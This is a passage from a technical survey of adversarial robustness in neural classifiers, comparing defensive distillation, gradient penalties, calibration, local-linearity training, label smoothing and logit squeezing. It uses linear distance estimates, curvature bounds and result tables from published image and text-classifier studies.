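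*On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that distillation also resists FGSM. Carlini and Wagner reported that it still does after the attacker divides the logits by $T$, but they couldn't explain why.

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, looked at what FGSM does to distilled networks without that division. On MNIST and on notMNIST, a similar dataset of letters, the attacked images were usually identical to the originals, because the gradient had vanished. A version of FGSM that aims for a particular wrong class worked normally. The formula explains the difference. If the attacker computes the loss for a wrong label $t$, its gradient is

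$$\nabla_x(-\log p_t) = \sum_{j \neq t} p_j\left(\nabla_x z_j - \nabla_x z_t\right)$$

When the network is almost certain of $y$, this is nearly $\nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_t$, so its norm is almost the full gradient gap. In the last row of the table above, the norm would be 3.0 instead of 0.00014.

A follow-up to the original work, *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), acknowledges that attackers can evade the defence and proposes a revised version.

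### Overconfident text classifiers

The same mistake can happen by accident. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, studied language models that classify short texts. Their main experiments used DeBERTa to sort film reviews into positive and negative. A model is miscalibrated if its confidence doesn't match how often it is right.

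Rescaling a trained model's logits changes its confidence without affecting its true robustness. In one experiment, scaling the logits up raised average confidence from 97.1% to 99.98%, and scaling them down lowered it to almost exactly 50%. DDi-AT, a form of adversarial training, also produced extreme confidence, but as a side effect. This was traced to a step that normalises the gradients during training.

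To remove the effect, they fitted a single temperature on held-out examples so that the probabilities matched the labels as well as possible. They ran the attacks on this calibrated copy and then tested the resulting texts on the original model. The table gives accuracy under four attacks. DeepWordBug changes characters, and the other three replace words.

| Model | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
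|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 31.4% | 17.8% | 20.4% | 20.1% |
| Logits scaled up | 37.7% | 54.4% | 59.3% | 65.6% |
| Logits scaled up, after calibration | 31.4% | 17.8% | 20.5% | 21.6% |
| DDi-AT | 39.2% | 56.5% | 61.1% | 66.7% |
| DDi-AT, after calibration | 31.8% | 18.4% | 23.1% | 22.9% |

Nearly all of the apparent gain from DDi-AT disappears. BAE uses only the model's predictions, not its gradients, but it also does worse on the overconfident models. It relies on changes in the probabilities when it tries a new word, and saturated probabilities hardly change.

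Calibration didn't strengthen the attack on the underconfident model, whose accuracy under PWWS was 25.2% before calibration and 27.6% after. Raina and colleagues then searched directly for the temperature at which an attack did the most damage, which lowered accuracy to 20.9%. This search is much slower, so they recommend ordinary calibration as the minimum for any robustness test.

They also report that training at a temperature of 200 produced a gain that calibration didn't remove. After calibration, accuracy was 26.8% rather than 18.8% under TextFooler and 35.2% rather than 21.1% under DeepWordBug. The training lowered ordinary accuracy by about one point. They suggest that it pushes the logits of different classes further apart. Larger logits alone can't explain the gain, since the gradient gap grows with them. The result also seems at odds with the distillation finding that training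 temperature made no difference to distances on MNIST, though the tasks and attacks are very different. A stronger attack might still shrink the gain.

### Correcting for confidence

Rescaling the logits doesn't change the ratio of the logit gap to the gradient gap, so the ratio avoids this distortion. Attacks can avoid it by using a scale-free loss such as DLR.

If only the loss gradient is available, fitting a temperature to each model first makes the comparison between models fairer. If two models' logits differ only by a constant factor, their fitted temperatures differ by the same factor, so their loss gradients are identical after the correction. But one temperature can't correct for differences in confidence between images, and the corrected norm still contains the probabilities of the wrong classes and is not a distance.

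### The case for penalising the loss gradient

Despite this flaw, there is a good reason to keep the loss gradient small during training. To a linear approximation, the highest loss that an $\ell_\infty$ attacker can cause with a budget of $\epsilon$ is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \epsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_1$$

Minimising the right side is therefore a first-order version of adversarial training that doesn't construct adversarial examples. Penalising the input gradient is a much older idea than adversarial examples. Ross and Doshi-Velez trace it to double backpropagation, a 1992 method by Drucker and Le Cun, so named because training must differentiate a gradient.

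In principle, a network could lower such a penalty by becoming overconfident. In the two-class example, multiplying the logits by ten cuts the penalty by a factor of almost 600. Ross and Doshi-Velez found no sign of this on MNIST. Their penalised networks gave wrong classes small but nonzero probabilities, while in distilled networks these probabilities vanished. Misclassified training images may help prevent overconfidence, because larger logits raise the penalty on them.

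Their own evidence of robustness is limited. They penalised the squared $\ell_2$ norm and tested small networks on MNIST, notMNIST and photographs of house numbers. The penalised networks resisted FGSM examples made for other networks, and when the perturbations were large, they generally did so better than adversarially trained networks. But they seemed vulnerable to examples made for themselves, which an attacker who knows the model would use.

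Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, derived robustness bounds to justify the penalty and reduced the computation it required. They estimated the gradient term by finite differences, comparing the loss at nearby points, which avoids double backpropagation. This let them train ImageNet models in 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards. They describe the earlier evidence as mixed and their own results as competitive with adversarial training. Not all later researchers accepted this assessment, as the ImageNet experiments below show.

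### Does the loss gradient grow with image size?

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier et al., 2019) argues that larger images make networks easier to attack. A simplified version of the argument uses one layer with $d$ input values. Standard initialisation gives the layer random weights of typical size $1/\sqrt{d}$, which keeps its output at about the same scale for any $d$. The slope for each input value is then also about $1/\sqrt{d}$, so the $\ell_2$ norm of the gradient doesn't depend on $d$, but the $\ell_1$ norm is about $d \times 1/\sqrt{d} = \sqrt{d}$.

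A 224 by 224 colour image has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so an $\ell_1$ norm that grows with the square root of that number would be about seven times larger. The same $\ell_\infty$ budget would then raise the loss seven times as much. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove this square-root growth for many standard architectures before training and report that it persists in trained networks, though stronger regularisation weakens it.

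The proof doesn't cover trained networks, and image size alone can't make a classifier less robust. Suppose we enlarge every image by replacing each pixel with a block of four copies. A classifier that averages each block and then applies the original network makes the same decisions as that network. Its $\ell_\infty$ input margins are also the same, because changing every pixel by at most $\epsilon$ changes each average by at most $\epsilon$. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues make a similar argument with enlarged MNIST digits in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (2018).

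The ratio also depends on the logit gap, and training may widen that gap too if larger images contain more evidence about the class. The square-root argument is therefore best read as a warning about the network's state at the start of training.

### Gradient penalties on ImageNet

The strongest evidence for the penalty comes from Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*. They regard earlier results on large datasets as inconclusive or poor. They trained a Swin Transformer, a modern image classifier, on ImageNet with a penalty on the $\ell_1$ norm of the loss gradient, using only unperturbed images. These are the accuracies under AutoAttack at three $\ell_\infty$ budgets:

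| Training | Unperturbed | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% |
| Adversarial training | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% |

Each training batch took 63% as long with the penalty as with three-step PGD adversarial training. A heavier penalty raised accuracy on perturbed images to 52.5% but lowered accuracy on unperturbed images by about 1.5 points.

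Saturation doesn't seem to explain these results. AutoAttack includes attacks that don't use the cross-entropy loss, and doubling the iterations of every attack except Square caused only another 0.02% of images to be misclassified. Examples made for the adversarially trained model were less effective against the penalised model than examples made for the penalised model itself. The opposite is often true when a model's gradients hide its weaknesses.

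The method works only under certain conditions, most importantly smooth activation functions. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues applied the penalty to a ResNet-50 with ReLUs, it reached 16.9% accuracy on unperturbed images and 6.8% under AutoAttack. With GeLUs, which resemble ReLUs without the sharp corner, it reached 60.3% and 30.0%. The same change raised the robust accuracy of adversarial training only from 31.6% to 32.6%. They attribute the penalty's poor results with ReLUs to jumps in the gradient when a unit switches on or off, which leave gradient descent with no guarantee of reducing the penalty. They also needed an adaptive optimiser and a low initial learning rate, and they started from a network already trained in the ordinary way.

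To first order, the penalty does the same thing as training on FGSM examples, but FGSM training collapsed partway through and the penalised model didn't. At one point the FGSM-trained model had 52% accuracy under FGSM and 9.8% under 100 steps of PGD.

Results on CIFAR-10 were similar, with 39.6% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 for the penalty and 42.1% for adversarial training. This adversarial baseline is rather weak, since Kanai and colleagues measured 48.0%. On ImageNet, the two robust models had loss gradients of about the same size at the original images, but the penalised model's gradient grew faster along the attack direction. Curvature, which a penalty at a single point doesn't measure, may therefore account for some of the remaining difference.

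### Comparing images by their loss gradients

Robust models do have smaller loss gradients on average. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues computed the $\ell_1$ norm for published models on 10,000 ImageNet images, and separated the images that a model still classified correctly under ten steps of PGD from the rest:

| Model | All images | Correct under PGD | Wrong under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 3,013 | 0.030 | 3,021 |
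| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 56.8 | 11.8 | 86.8 |
| Swin-B, ordinary | 3,892 | 546 | 3,983 |
| Swin-B, adversarially trained | 37.4 | 11.0 | 75.9 |

Within each model, the norm is much smaller for the images that survive attack. Part of this difference arises because the last column includes images that the model misclassifies before any perturbation, which make up more than half of the column for the adversarially trained Swin-B. Their norms are large partly because the model gives the wrong class a high probability.

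The first row seems to show saturation. Only 0.25% of the images survived PGD on the ordinary ResNet-50, and their average loss gradient norm was about 400 times smaller than that of the surviving images on the robust ResNet-50. AutoAttack reduced the ordinary model's accuracy to zero, even though these images would rank as the safest in the table by loss gradient norm.

*The Easy Path to Robustness* (Ramesh, Roy and colleagues, 2025) averages each image's loss-gradient norm over all the epochs of training to measure how hard the image is to learn. Confidence may distort this average less than it distorts the norm measured after training, because the average includes early epochs, before the network is confident. An image that ends up saturated therefore still gets a meaningful score. On CIFAR-10 with ordinary training, accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, at one tenth of the usual 8/255 budget,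 fell steadily as this score rose. Training only on images with low scores raised adversarial accuracy by up to 7% over other methods of choosing a subset.

This supports using the averaged norm to rank images within a dataset. It is weaker evidence about distances to the boundary, because the classifier keeps assigning high probabilities to wrong classes on images that are hard to learn, which raises the norm even if the gradient gap is ordinary. PGD on the cross-entropy loss also follows the same gradient that the score measures, so some low-scoring images may have survived the attack because that gradient was small.

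## How accurate the ratio is, and when curvature makes it wrong

The linear distance estimate assumes that the gradients at an image stay the same all the way to the decision boundary. Researchers have tested the estimate by counting how many images it predicts will survive an attack, and by comparing it, image by image, with the distances that attacks find.

### Predicted and measured accuracy

Shafahi and colleagues counted. For each model they computed the ratio at every image and predicted that an image would survive if its ratio was larger than the budget. They then attacked the same models, once through the cross-entropy loss and once through the difference of logits:

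| Model | $\ell_\infty$ budget | Predicted accuracy | Measured, cross-entropy | Measured, logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 0.3 | 0.0% | 7.05% | 0.23% |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 0.3 | 56.73% | 95.25% | 95.41% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 8/255 | 0.0% | 13.33% | 10.64% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 8/255 | 54.97% | 56.22% | 55.57% |

They describe the prediction as fairly accurate on CIFAR-10 and a good ballpark figure on MNIST. The last row looks impressive, with errors of only 1.25 and 0.60 percentage points.

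But the measured figures in that row come from FGSM, a one-step attack. Another table in the same paper lists the same two numbers as the model's accuracy under FGSM, and 45.84% and 46.90% as its accuracy under 20 steps of PGD. Against PGD on the cross-entropy loss, the prediction is 9 points too high. AutoAttack lowers the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues a little further, to 44.0%.

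We should expect the match with FGSM. The ratio is derived from the effect one sign step on a logit difference would have if the slopes stayed constant, and FGSM takes almost the same step in the real network. The agreement therefore shows that the lead shrinks roughly as predicted along one direction. PGD recomputes the gradient as it moves, so it can find adversarial examples that the first gradient doesn't point to. The match with FGSM is also only in overall accuracy, which the ratio could predict correctly even if it were too large for a tenth of the images and too small for another tenth.

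On adversarially trained MNIST, the ratio errs in the other direction and predicts too low an accuracy. The MNIST model from Mądry and colleagues keeps 93.20% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD. A weak attack can't explain the difference, because a stronger one would have to break more than a third of all the images to bring accuracy down to the prediction. The budget of 0.3 is almost ten times 8/255, so the slopes can change much more within it.

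For the ordinary CIFAR-10 model, the predicted accuracy of 0% is probably closer to the truth than the 13% measured with FGSM. AutoAttack reduced a similar ordinary network to 0% at this budget in the comparison by Ganz and colleagues. FGSM leaves 13% because it moves the full 8/255 in a direction that is reliable only over a much shorter distance. This is an easy test for the ratio, though, since any estimate below 8/255 counts as correct.

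### Predicted and measured distances

Etmann and colleagues compared the estimate with the $\ell_2$ distances that three attacks found on the networks they had trained with a loss-gradient penalty. The simplest attack searches in a straight line along the loss gradient. The other two, the Carlini-Wagner attack and an iterative attack similar to PGD, consistently found shorter perturbations on ImageNet. The median estimate was realistic compared with the attacks' median distances.

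They also plotted the estimate against the Carlini-Wagner distance for individual images, and the two were highly correlated on both an ImageNet model and an MNIST model. This is better evidence than the match with FGSM, because Carlini-Wagner is a stronger attack and the plot compares the two quantities image by image. They conclude that the estimate is adequate even for the highly nonlinear networks used on ImageNet.

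Etmann and colleagues report no correlation coefficient, and a correlation can't detect an error that affects every image equally. If every estimated distance were 20% too long, the correlation would be perfect, but some images would be wrongly counted as robust at a given perturbation budget. Etmann and colleagues also suspect that the gradient penalty made their ImageNet models more linear, so the estimate may be less accurate on networks trained in other ways.

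### Errors in both directions

The earlier example with a ReLU showed that an abrupt change of slope can make the estimate too long or too short. Smooth curvature has the same effect. Suppose that the input is a single number, that $x$ is the distance moved in the positive direction, and that the correct class starts with a lead of 1:

| Lead after moving $x$ | Slope at the start | Linear distance estimate | True distance |
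|---|---|---|---|
| $1 - x - 5x^2$ | −1 | 1 | 0.358 |
| $1 - 20x^2$ | 0 | infinite | 0.224 |
| $0.2 + 0.8e^{-5x}$ | −4 | 0.25 | infinite |

In the first row, the lead shrinks slowly at first and then faster. Its slope steepens from −1 to −4.6 by the time the lead reaches zero, so the estimate is nearly three times the true distance.

In the second row, the starting point is at the top of a hill, so the gradient gap is zero, the ratio is infinite, and an attack that starts there has no direction to follow. A random starting point helps an attacker a lot here. After a move of 0.1, the lead is 0.8 and the slope is −4, so the linear model now predicts a tie at 0.3, much closer to the truth.

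The lead in the third row drops quickly and then levels off at 0.2. The linear model predicts a tie at 0.25, but the lead there is still 0.43 and never reaches zero. Ranking the three inputs by their estimates would place the only safe one as the least robust.

The error for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model is in the same direction as in the first two rows, and the error for the MNIST model is in the same direction as in the third row.

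### A correction for curvature

We can correct the estimate if we know how fast the gradient difference can change. Write $m$ for the lead over one competitor at the image, and $G$ for the gradient gap. Suppose that moving the image by a distance $r$ changes the gradient difference by at most $Kr$, measured in the same norm as the gradient gap. After a move of $tr$ the lead can be shrinking at a rate of at most $G + Ktr$. Adding up these rates along the whole path gives

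$$\text{lead after moving } r \;\geq\; m - \int_0^1 (G + Ktr)\,r\,dt \;=\; m - Gr - \tfrac{1}{2}Kr^2$$

The competitor can't catch up while the right side is positive. Solving the quadratic gives the safe radius:

$$r_{safe} = \frac{2m}{G + \sqrt{G^2 + 2Km}}$$

If $K$ is zero, the radius is $m/G$, the ordinary estimate. If the gradient gap $G$ is zero, the ordinary estimate is infinite, but the radius is $\sqrt{2m/K}$, which is finite. Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant multiplies $m$, $G$ and $K$ by the same constant, so the radius does not change.

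The first two examples have constant curvature, with $K$ equal to 10 and 40, and the formula gives their true distances of 0.358 and 0.224 exactly. In the third example, $K$ is 20 for positive $x$ and the safe radius is 0.174. This guarantee is valid but very conservative, since the lead never reaches zero.

The same assumption can also limit how far away the boundary is. An attacker who moves in the most efficient direction reduces the lead to at most $m - Gr + \frac{1}{2}Kr^2$. If $G^2$ is at least $2Km$, this reaches zero at

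$$r_{max} = \frac{2m}{G + \sqrt{G^2 - 2Km}}$$

so the boundary with this competitor is no farther away than that, if we ignore the limits on pixel values. How tight the two bounds are depends only on $Km/G^2$. This number is the largest possible change in the gradient difference over the estimated distance, as a fraction of the gradient gap:

| $Km/G^2$ | Shortest possible distance, relative to the estimate | Longest possible distance, relative to the estimate |
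|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 1.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.73 | no limit |
| 4 | 0.50 | no limit |

If the gradient difference can change by at most a tenth of its size on the way to the predicted boundary, the estimate is right to within about 6%. If it can change by more than half its size, the true distance may be far longer than the estimate, or there may be no boundary with that competing class.

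$K$ has to hold everywhere within the radius, not only at the image. A ReLU network's gradients jump whenever a unit switches on or off, so no finite $K$ exists for a region that contains such a jump. The formula therefore suits networks with smooth activations.

### Training networks to be locally linear

Two training methods from 2019 aim to reduce this kind of error, although both work with the loss instead of the logits. The first is curvature regularisation (CURE), from Moosavi-Dezfooli and co-authors. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens and colleagues, 2019) describes CURE as an imitation of adversarial training, which lowers the curvature of the loss around the training images. CURE aims to reduce the loss's equivalent of $K$, and it concentrates on the direction of the loss gradient because the curvature tends to be highest there.

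Qin and colleagues proposed the second method, local linearity regularisation. They measure the largest error that the linear approximation of the loss makes anywhere within the budget:

$$\gamma(\epsilon, x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} \left| L(x+\delta) - L(x) - \delta^\top \nabla_x L(x) \right|$$

An attacker can change the loss by at most the linear prediction $|\delta^\top \nabla_x L(x)|$ plus $\gamma$, the largest error of that prediction over the allowed perturbations. One training method penalises both terms. It uses a few gradient steps to search for the perturbation where the linear prediction is least accurate, and applies the penalty there. In experiments, penalising $\gamma$ alone can be enough, but including the gradient term works better on some datasets, especially ImageNet.

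Let $\gamma_m$ be the largest error, over all perturbations within the budget, in the linear approximation of the lead over a competitor. If $m - G\epsilon > \gamma_m$, no perturbation within the budget lets this competitor catch up, and if $m - G\epsilon < -\gamma_m$, the sign step succeeds. The ratio can therefore be wrong about robustness at $\epsilon$ only for images where $m$ and $G\epsilon$ differ by at most $\gamma_m$. This test works for ReLU networks because it depends on the lead's values, not on how its gradient changes. But finding $\gamma_m$ requires searching the whole budget, so in practice an attack can only provide a lower bound on it.

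On CIFAR-10, $\gamma$ depended strongly on the number of PGD steps in the training attack. When Qin and colleagues trained a network against one or two steps, $\gamma$ on the training images was around 10. With four or more steps, it was around 0.1. A classifier that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of only 2.3, so an error of 10 makes the linear approximation useless. Training against a weak attack can evidently produce a network that resists that attack mainly because its loss surface is too curved for a few gradient steps to find adversarial examples.

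They then tested several training methods at 8/255. The weak attack in the table takes 20 sign steps, the strong one follows the difference between the correct logit and the highest competitor, and the strongest one attacks every competitor in turn. All four networks have the same architecture and a smooth version of the ReLU:

| Training method | Unperturbed | Weak | Strong | Very strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
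| Adversarial training | 85.1% | 56.8% | 54.0% | 48.8% |
| CURE | 84.3% | 48.6% | 47.3% | 45.4% |
| TRADES | 87.4% | 51.6% | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| Local linearity regularisation | 86.8% | 54.2% | 53.0% | 51.1% |

Adversarial training loses 8 points between the weak attack and the strongest one, while CURE and local linearity regularisation each lose about 3. TRADES loses only 2, although it has no explicit term for linearity. CURE is almost 6 points less robust than local linearity regularisation, despite the similar loss. This fits the formula, because a small $K$ makes $m/G$ a better estimate of the distance to the decision boundary, but the estimated distance can still be small.

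Qin and colleagues report 47% accuracy on ImageNet against perturbations of 4/255, with training five times faster than adversarial training. They tested only 1,000 images because of the computation involved, and the work predates AutoAttack.

Because $\gamma$ is computed from the loss, a saturated softmax can make it small without making the logits more linear. Measuring the error of the linear approximation to the logit gap avoids this problem.

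### Testing linearity in robust models

Melamed and colleagues tested linearity more directly, to justify MALT, their attack that ranks target classes by the ratio. They took robust models for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, moved each test image in 100 small steps to the edge of the budget, and measured how far the gradient had drifted from its starting value:

$$\alpha = \frac{\|\nabla N(x) - \nabla N(x+v)\|}{\|\nabla N(x)\|}$$

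Here $N$ is the network and $v$ is the change made so far. In random directions the drift stayed very small. In the direction of the gradient, each step changed the gradient only slightly, but these changes accumulated into a larger drift. The average drift was nearly the same on both datasets, although an ImageNet image has 49 times as many input values. If $N$ were the lead over one competitor and $v$ were as long as the estimated distance, $\alpha$ would be the observed counterpart of $Km/G^2$.

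They also plotted the logits along the path to an adversarial example beside their linear approximation, and the two looked alike. But the logits looked less linear on an ImageNet photograph that AutoAttack had failed to break. Melamed and colleagues suspect that such images are hard to attack because the network is less linear around them, and that they account for the large spread in $\alpha$. If so, the ratio is least reliable on the images where attacks fail, which is where an independent estimate would be most useful.

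The theoretical support covers a simple case, networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation, trained on data that lies in a low-dimensional flat subspace. For these networks, it has been proved that the gradient changes little relative to its size when the perturbation is perpendicular to the data and short enough. Earlier work had shown that adversarial examples exist in these perpendicular directions.

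MALT's advantage over AutoAttack is tiny in terms of accuracy. Across nine models it ranged from zero to 0.07 percentage points, or at most 7 of 10,000 CIFAR-100 images and 3 of 5,000 ImageNet images. Computing the ratio for all 1,000 ImageNet classes instead of the top 100 gave the same accuracy on the one model tested.

MALT may miss some successful attacks because of its choice of norm. The lemma behind its ranking is about the nearest $\ell_2$ perturbation, but the attacks have an $\ell_\infty$ budget, for which the gradient gap should be measured in the $\ell_1$ norm. Using the $\ell_2$ norm instead can change the order of the competitors.

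### Gradient stability in 2026

More recent work has compared how stable the gradients of ordinary and robust networks are. Jiang and Chen (2026), in *The Scissors Effect*, wanted to know when randomly resizing images helps an attack carry over from one model to another. As part of this they changed each pixel value of 200 ImageNet photographs at random by up to 1/255 and computed the average cosine between the loss gradients before and after:

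| Model | Training | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | ordinary | 0.36 |
| ResNet-50 | ordinary | 0.64 |
| ConvNeXt-B | ordinary | 0.87 |
| ViT-B/16 | ordinary | 0.90 |
| ResNet-50 (Engstrom and co-authors) | adversarial | 0.98 |
| ViT-B (Mo and co-authors) | adversarial | 1.00 |

The other four ordinary classifiers they measured fall between 0.74 and 0.84. If the gradient keeps its length and only turns, a cosine of 0.98 means that it drifts by 20% of its length, 0.64 means 85% and 0.36 means 113%. Barely visible noise is enough to make the ordinary Swin-B's gradient almost unrelated to the original one.

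The ratio's accuracy also depends on the distance to the boundary, so Jiang and Chen's results don't show that it works for robust networks and fails for ordinary ones. Most ordinary ImageNet models misclassify nearly every image after an attack of 1/255, so the boundary is closer than the points Jiang and Chen sampled, and the gradient may change much less on the way there. For a robust model, the boundary is often several times farther away than 1/255, which gives the gradient more room to change. Jiang and Chen also measured loss gradients, which depend on the model's confidence as well as on the logits.

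Unstable gradients can make a network look robust when it isn't. Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, trained image classifiers by reinforcement learning. The network guessed a class and got a reward if the guess was right, and half the time the training procedure replaced its guess with a random one. On CIFAR-10, a small network trained this way had 56% accuracy under PGD attack, compared with 5% for the same network with ordinary training.

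The average length of the loss gradient at the original images was nearly the same for the two networks, at 1.95 and 2.16. Most of the difference between them appeared only after PGD had moved away from those images. In the ordinary network, consecutive gradients had a cosine of about 0.8, so the attack kept going in roughly the same direction. In the other network, the cosine fell to about −0.2 at times, so that each step partly reversed the one before, and the gradient was also about six times shorter.

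Other attacks removed nearly all of the advantage. These are the accuracies of the two networks under three parts of AutoAttack, and under adversarial examples that Zou and colleagues made with PGD for the ordinary network:

| Attack | Ordinary training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 5.0% | 55.8% |
| AutoAttack's PGD on cross-entropy | 15.4% | 16.7% |
| AutoAttack's targeted PGD | 13.6% | 13.7% |
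| Square Attack | 11.6% | 12.0% |
| Examples made for the ordinary network | 5.8% | 8.3% |

The rows shouldn't be compared with each other, because the ordinary network does better under AutoAttack's components than under plain PGD, which suggests that the budgets differ. Within each row, the networks are almost equal except under plain PGD. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning leaves the adversarial examples in place and mainly makes them harder to find. Combining it with adversarial training raised accuracy under every component of AutoAttack, and that gain is harder to dismiss. Under Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, accuracy rose from 19.6% to 32.4%.

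### Untrained convolutional networks

There is one setting where theory shows that the ratio is nearly right. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, study two-class convolutional networks with random weights. The sign of a single output gives the decision, so the size of the output plays the part of the lead. Their proof rests on three facts, each of which holds with high probability for constants $a$ and $C$:

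1. The size of the output is at most $a$.
2. The $\ell_2$ norm of its gradient is at least $C$.
3. Within a distance of $2a/C$, the gradient changes by at most $C/3$.

The gradient therefore keeps at least two thirds of its minimum size throughout that neighbourhood. Following it for a distance of $2a/C$ changes the output by at least $4a/3$, which is more than enough to flip the sign. They also prove that a single gradient step of suitable length can flip the sign. For typical inputs, the length of this step is $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$ up to a constant factor, where $d$ is the number of input values. In general, no attack could succeed with a much smaller change, because even a random linear classifier requires a change of about that size.

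The three facts also limit how far the ratio can be from the true distance. The output moves towards zero at no less than 2/3 of its initial rate in the best direction, and no faster than 4/3 of that rate in any direction. The true distance is therefore between 0.75 and 1.5 times the linear distance estimate.

This result explains why untrained networks are vulnerable without appealing to curvature. Daniely and Mehalel assume a fixed number of layers, layer widths that don't grow much and a smooth activation, which excludes the standard ReLU. Training can change the size and stability of the gradients, as Zou and colleagues' networks show, so the range of 0.75 to 1.5 doesn't carry over to trained networks.

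### Checks that expose a misleading ratio

The simplest check is to move the image by the estimated distance in the direction given by the linear model and see whether the two classes tie, which takes one forward pass. In the example where the lead levels off, 43% of the original lead remains at the predicted tie. In the example where the decline steepens, the competitor is ahead by 5 at that point. Either result shows that the slope has changed along the way. When the gradient gap is close to zero, the estimate is very large or has no clear direction, and recomputing the ratio from a few nearby points can reveal a boundary that the original gradient didn't.

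A tie at the predicted point doesn't rule out a shorter route in another direction, so the next step is to compare the estimate with a strong attack. Any adversarial example closer than the estimated distance proves that the estimate is too large. A large difference between one-step and many-step attacks suggests that the estimate may be unreliable across the whole model. Shafahi and colleagues found that accuracy was 10 points lower under 20-step PGD than under FGSM, and the accuracy of one of their logit-squeezed models kept falling as they added steps.

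If PGD finds no adversarial example even well beyond the estimated distance, the estimate may be too short, as it seems to be on adversarially trained MNIST, or PGD may have missed adversarial examples that exist, as it did on the networks trained by reinforcement learning. Attacks that don't follow the model's own gradients, such as Square Attack or adversarial examples made for a different model, can help to tell these apart.

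Measuring the drift of the gradient difference between the image and the predicted boundary also helps. The measurement should use the difference between the two logits, not either logit's own gradient. It should also follow the path of an attack, because the logit difference can be almost linear in nearly every direction and still curve sharply in the direction of the attack. Melamed and colleagues found much less drift in random directions, and random sampling missed the adversarial examples in the models with imbalanced gradients.

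## What the measures say about adversarial training, label smoothing and logit squeezing

Adversarial training raises a network's ratio of logit gap to gradient gap. Shafahi and colleagues measured the two gaps separately on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found that adversarial training shrinks both, but the ratio rises because the gradient gap shrinks much more. In the cat example, if the logit gap between cat and dog fell from 2 to 1 and the gradient gap fell from 61 to 15, the distance estimate would double, from about 8/255 to 17/255.

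Some of the shrinkage is a change of scale, which doesn't affect the ratio. The logits get smaller, and a stronger training attack makes them smaller still. The gradient gap falls by more than this change of scale, and the extra fall helps. The gradients mainly get shorter, although they also become slightly better aligned.

### Why the logit gap shrinks

Shafahi and colleagues attribute the smaller logit gaps to the cross-entropy loss, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. A network makes many more mistakes when it trains on adversarial examples, so being less confident lowers its loss. Suppose a two-class network has the same logit gap on every image. The gap that minimises its average loss is 4.6 if it classifies 99% of the images correctly, and 1.1 if it classifies 75% correctly.

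Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, found the same shrinkage. In adversarially trained networks, the logit gap was most often close to zero and rarely above 5. Yet within those networks, as in most of those Ngnawé and colleagues tested, the images with the largest gaps were the most likely to survive an attack. Small logit gaps can be typical of both robust models and fragile images because gradient gaps differ greatly between ordinary and robust models, but apparently much less between images in one robust model.

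Seguin and colleagues also tracked the logits through 200 epochs of training. Late in adversarial training, the largest logits grew to a high average on training images but remained mostly small on test images, and the networks stayed robust. This fits the cross-entropy explanation, since an overfitted network can make confident predictions on its training images, even perturbed ones, without incurring a high loss. It also shows that a network can be robust without having small logits on its training data.

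### Label smoothing and logit squeezing

Training on seven-step PGD examples takes about eight times as much computation per iteration as ordinary training. Shafahi and colleagues tried two existing methods, label smoothing and logit squeezing, to see whether shrinking the logits directly would also shrink the gradients, without any adversarial examples.

Label smoothing changes the training labels. An ordinary label $y_{hot}$ gives the correct class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. With $N$ classes and a smoothing strength $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the new label is

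$$y_{smooth} = (1-\alpha)\,y_{hot} + \frac{\alpha}{N}$$

For ten classes and $\alpha = 0.2$, the correct class gets 0.82 and each other class 0.02. A network matches these targets exactly when every logit gap is $\log(0.82/0.02)$, or 3.7. At $\alpha = 0.95$, the targets are 0.145 and 0.095 and the ideal logit gap is only 0.42. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, show the effect by rewriting the loss:

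$$L_{smooth} = L + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{j \neq y}(z_y - z_j)$$

Here $L$ is the ordinary cross-entropy, which rewards larger logit gaps, and the new term penalises them.

Goibert and Dohmatob generalise this result in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (2019). The penalty depends on which classes receive the probability taken from the correct one. Giving it all to the class with the lowest logit, which they call adversarial label smoothing, penalises the largest logit gap, while giving it to the runner-up penalises the logit margin. They report that smoothing improved robustness to FGSM, an iterative version of FGSM, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack.

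They also study a linear classifier, for which the ratio is exact and gradients can't mislead an attacker. In their example, some input features separate the two classes strongly and others only weakly. The most accurate classifier on unperturbed data weights all the features equally. The most robust one ignores any feature whose average value in each class is no larger than the perturbation budget, because an attacker can cancel it. Adversarial label smoothing gave the stronger features more weight and did better under attack. This gain is real and comes from choosing better features, but a deep network may not respond to smoothed labels in the same way.

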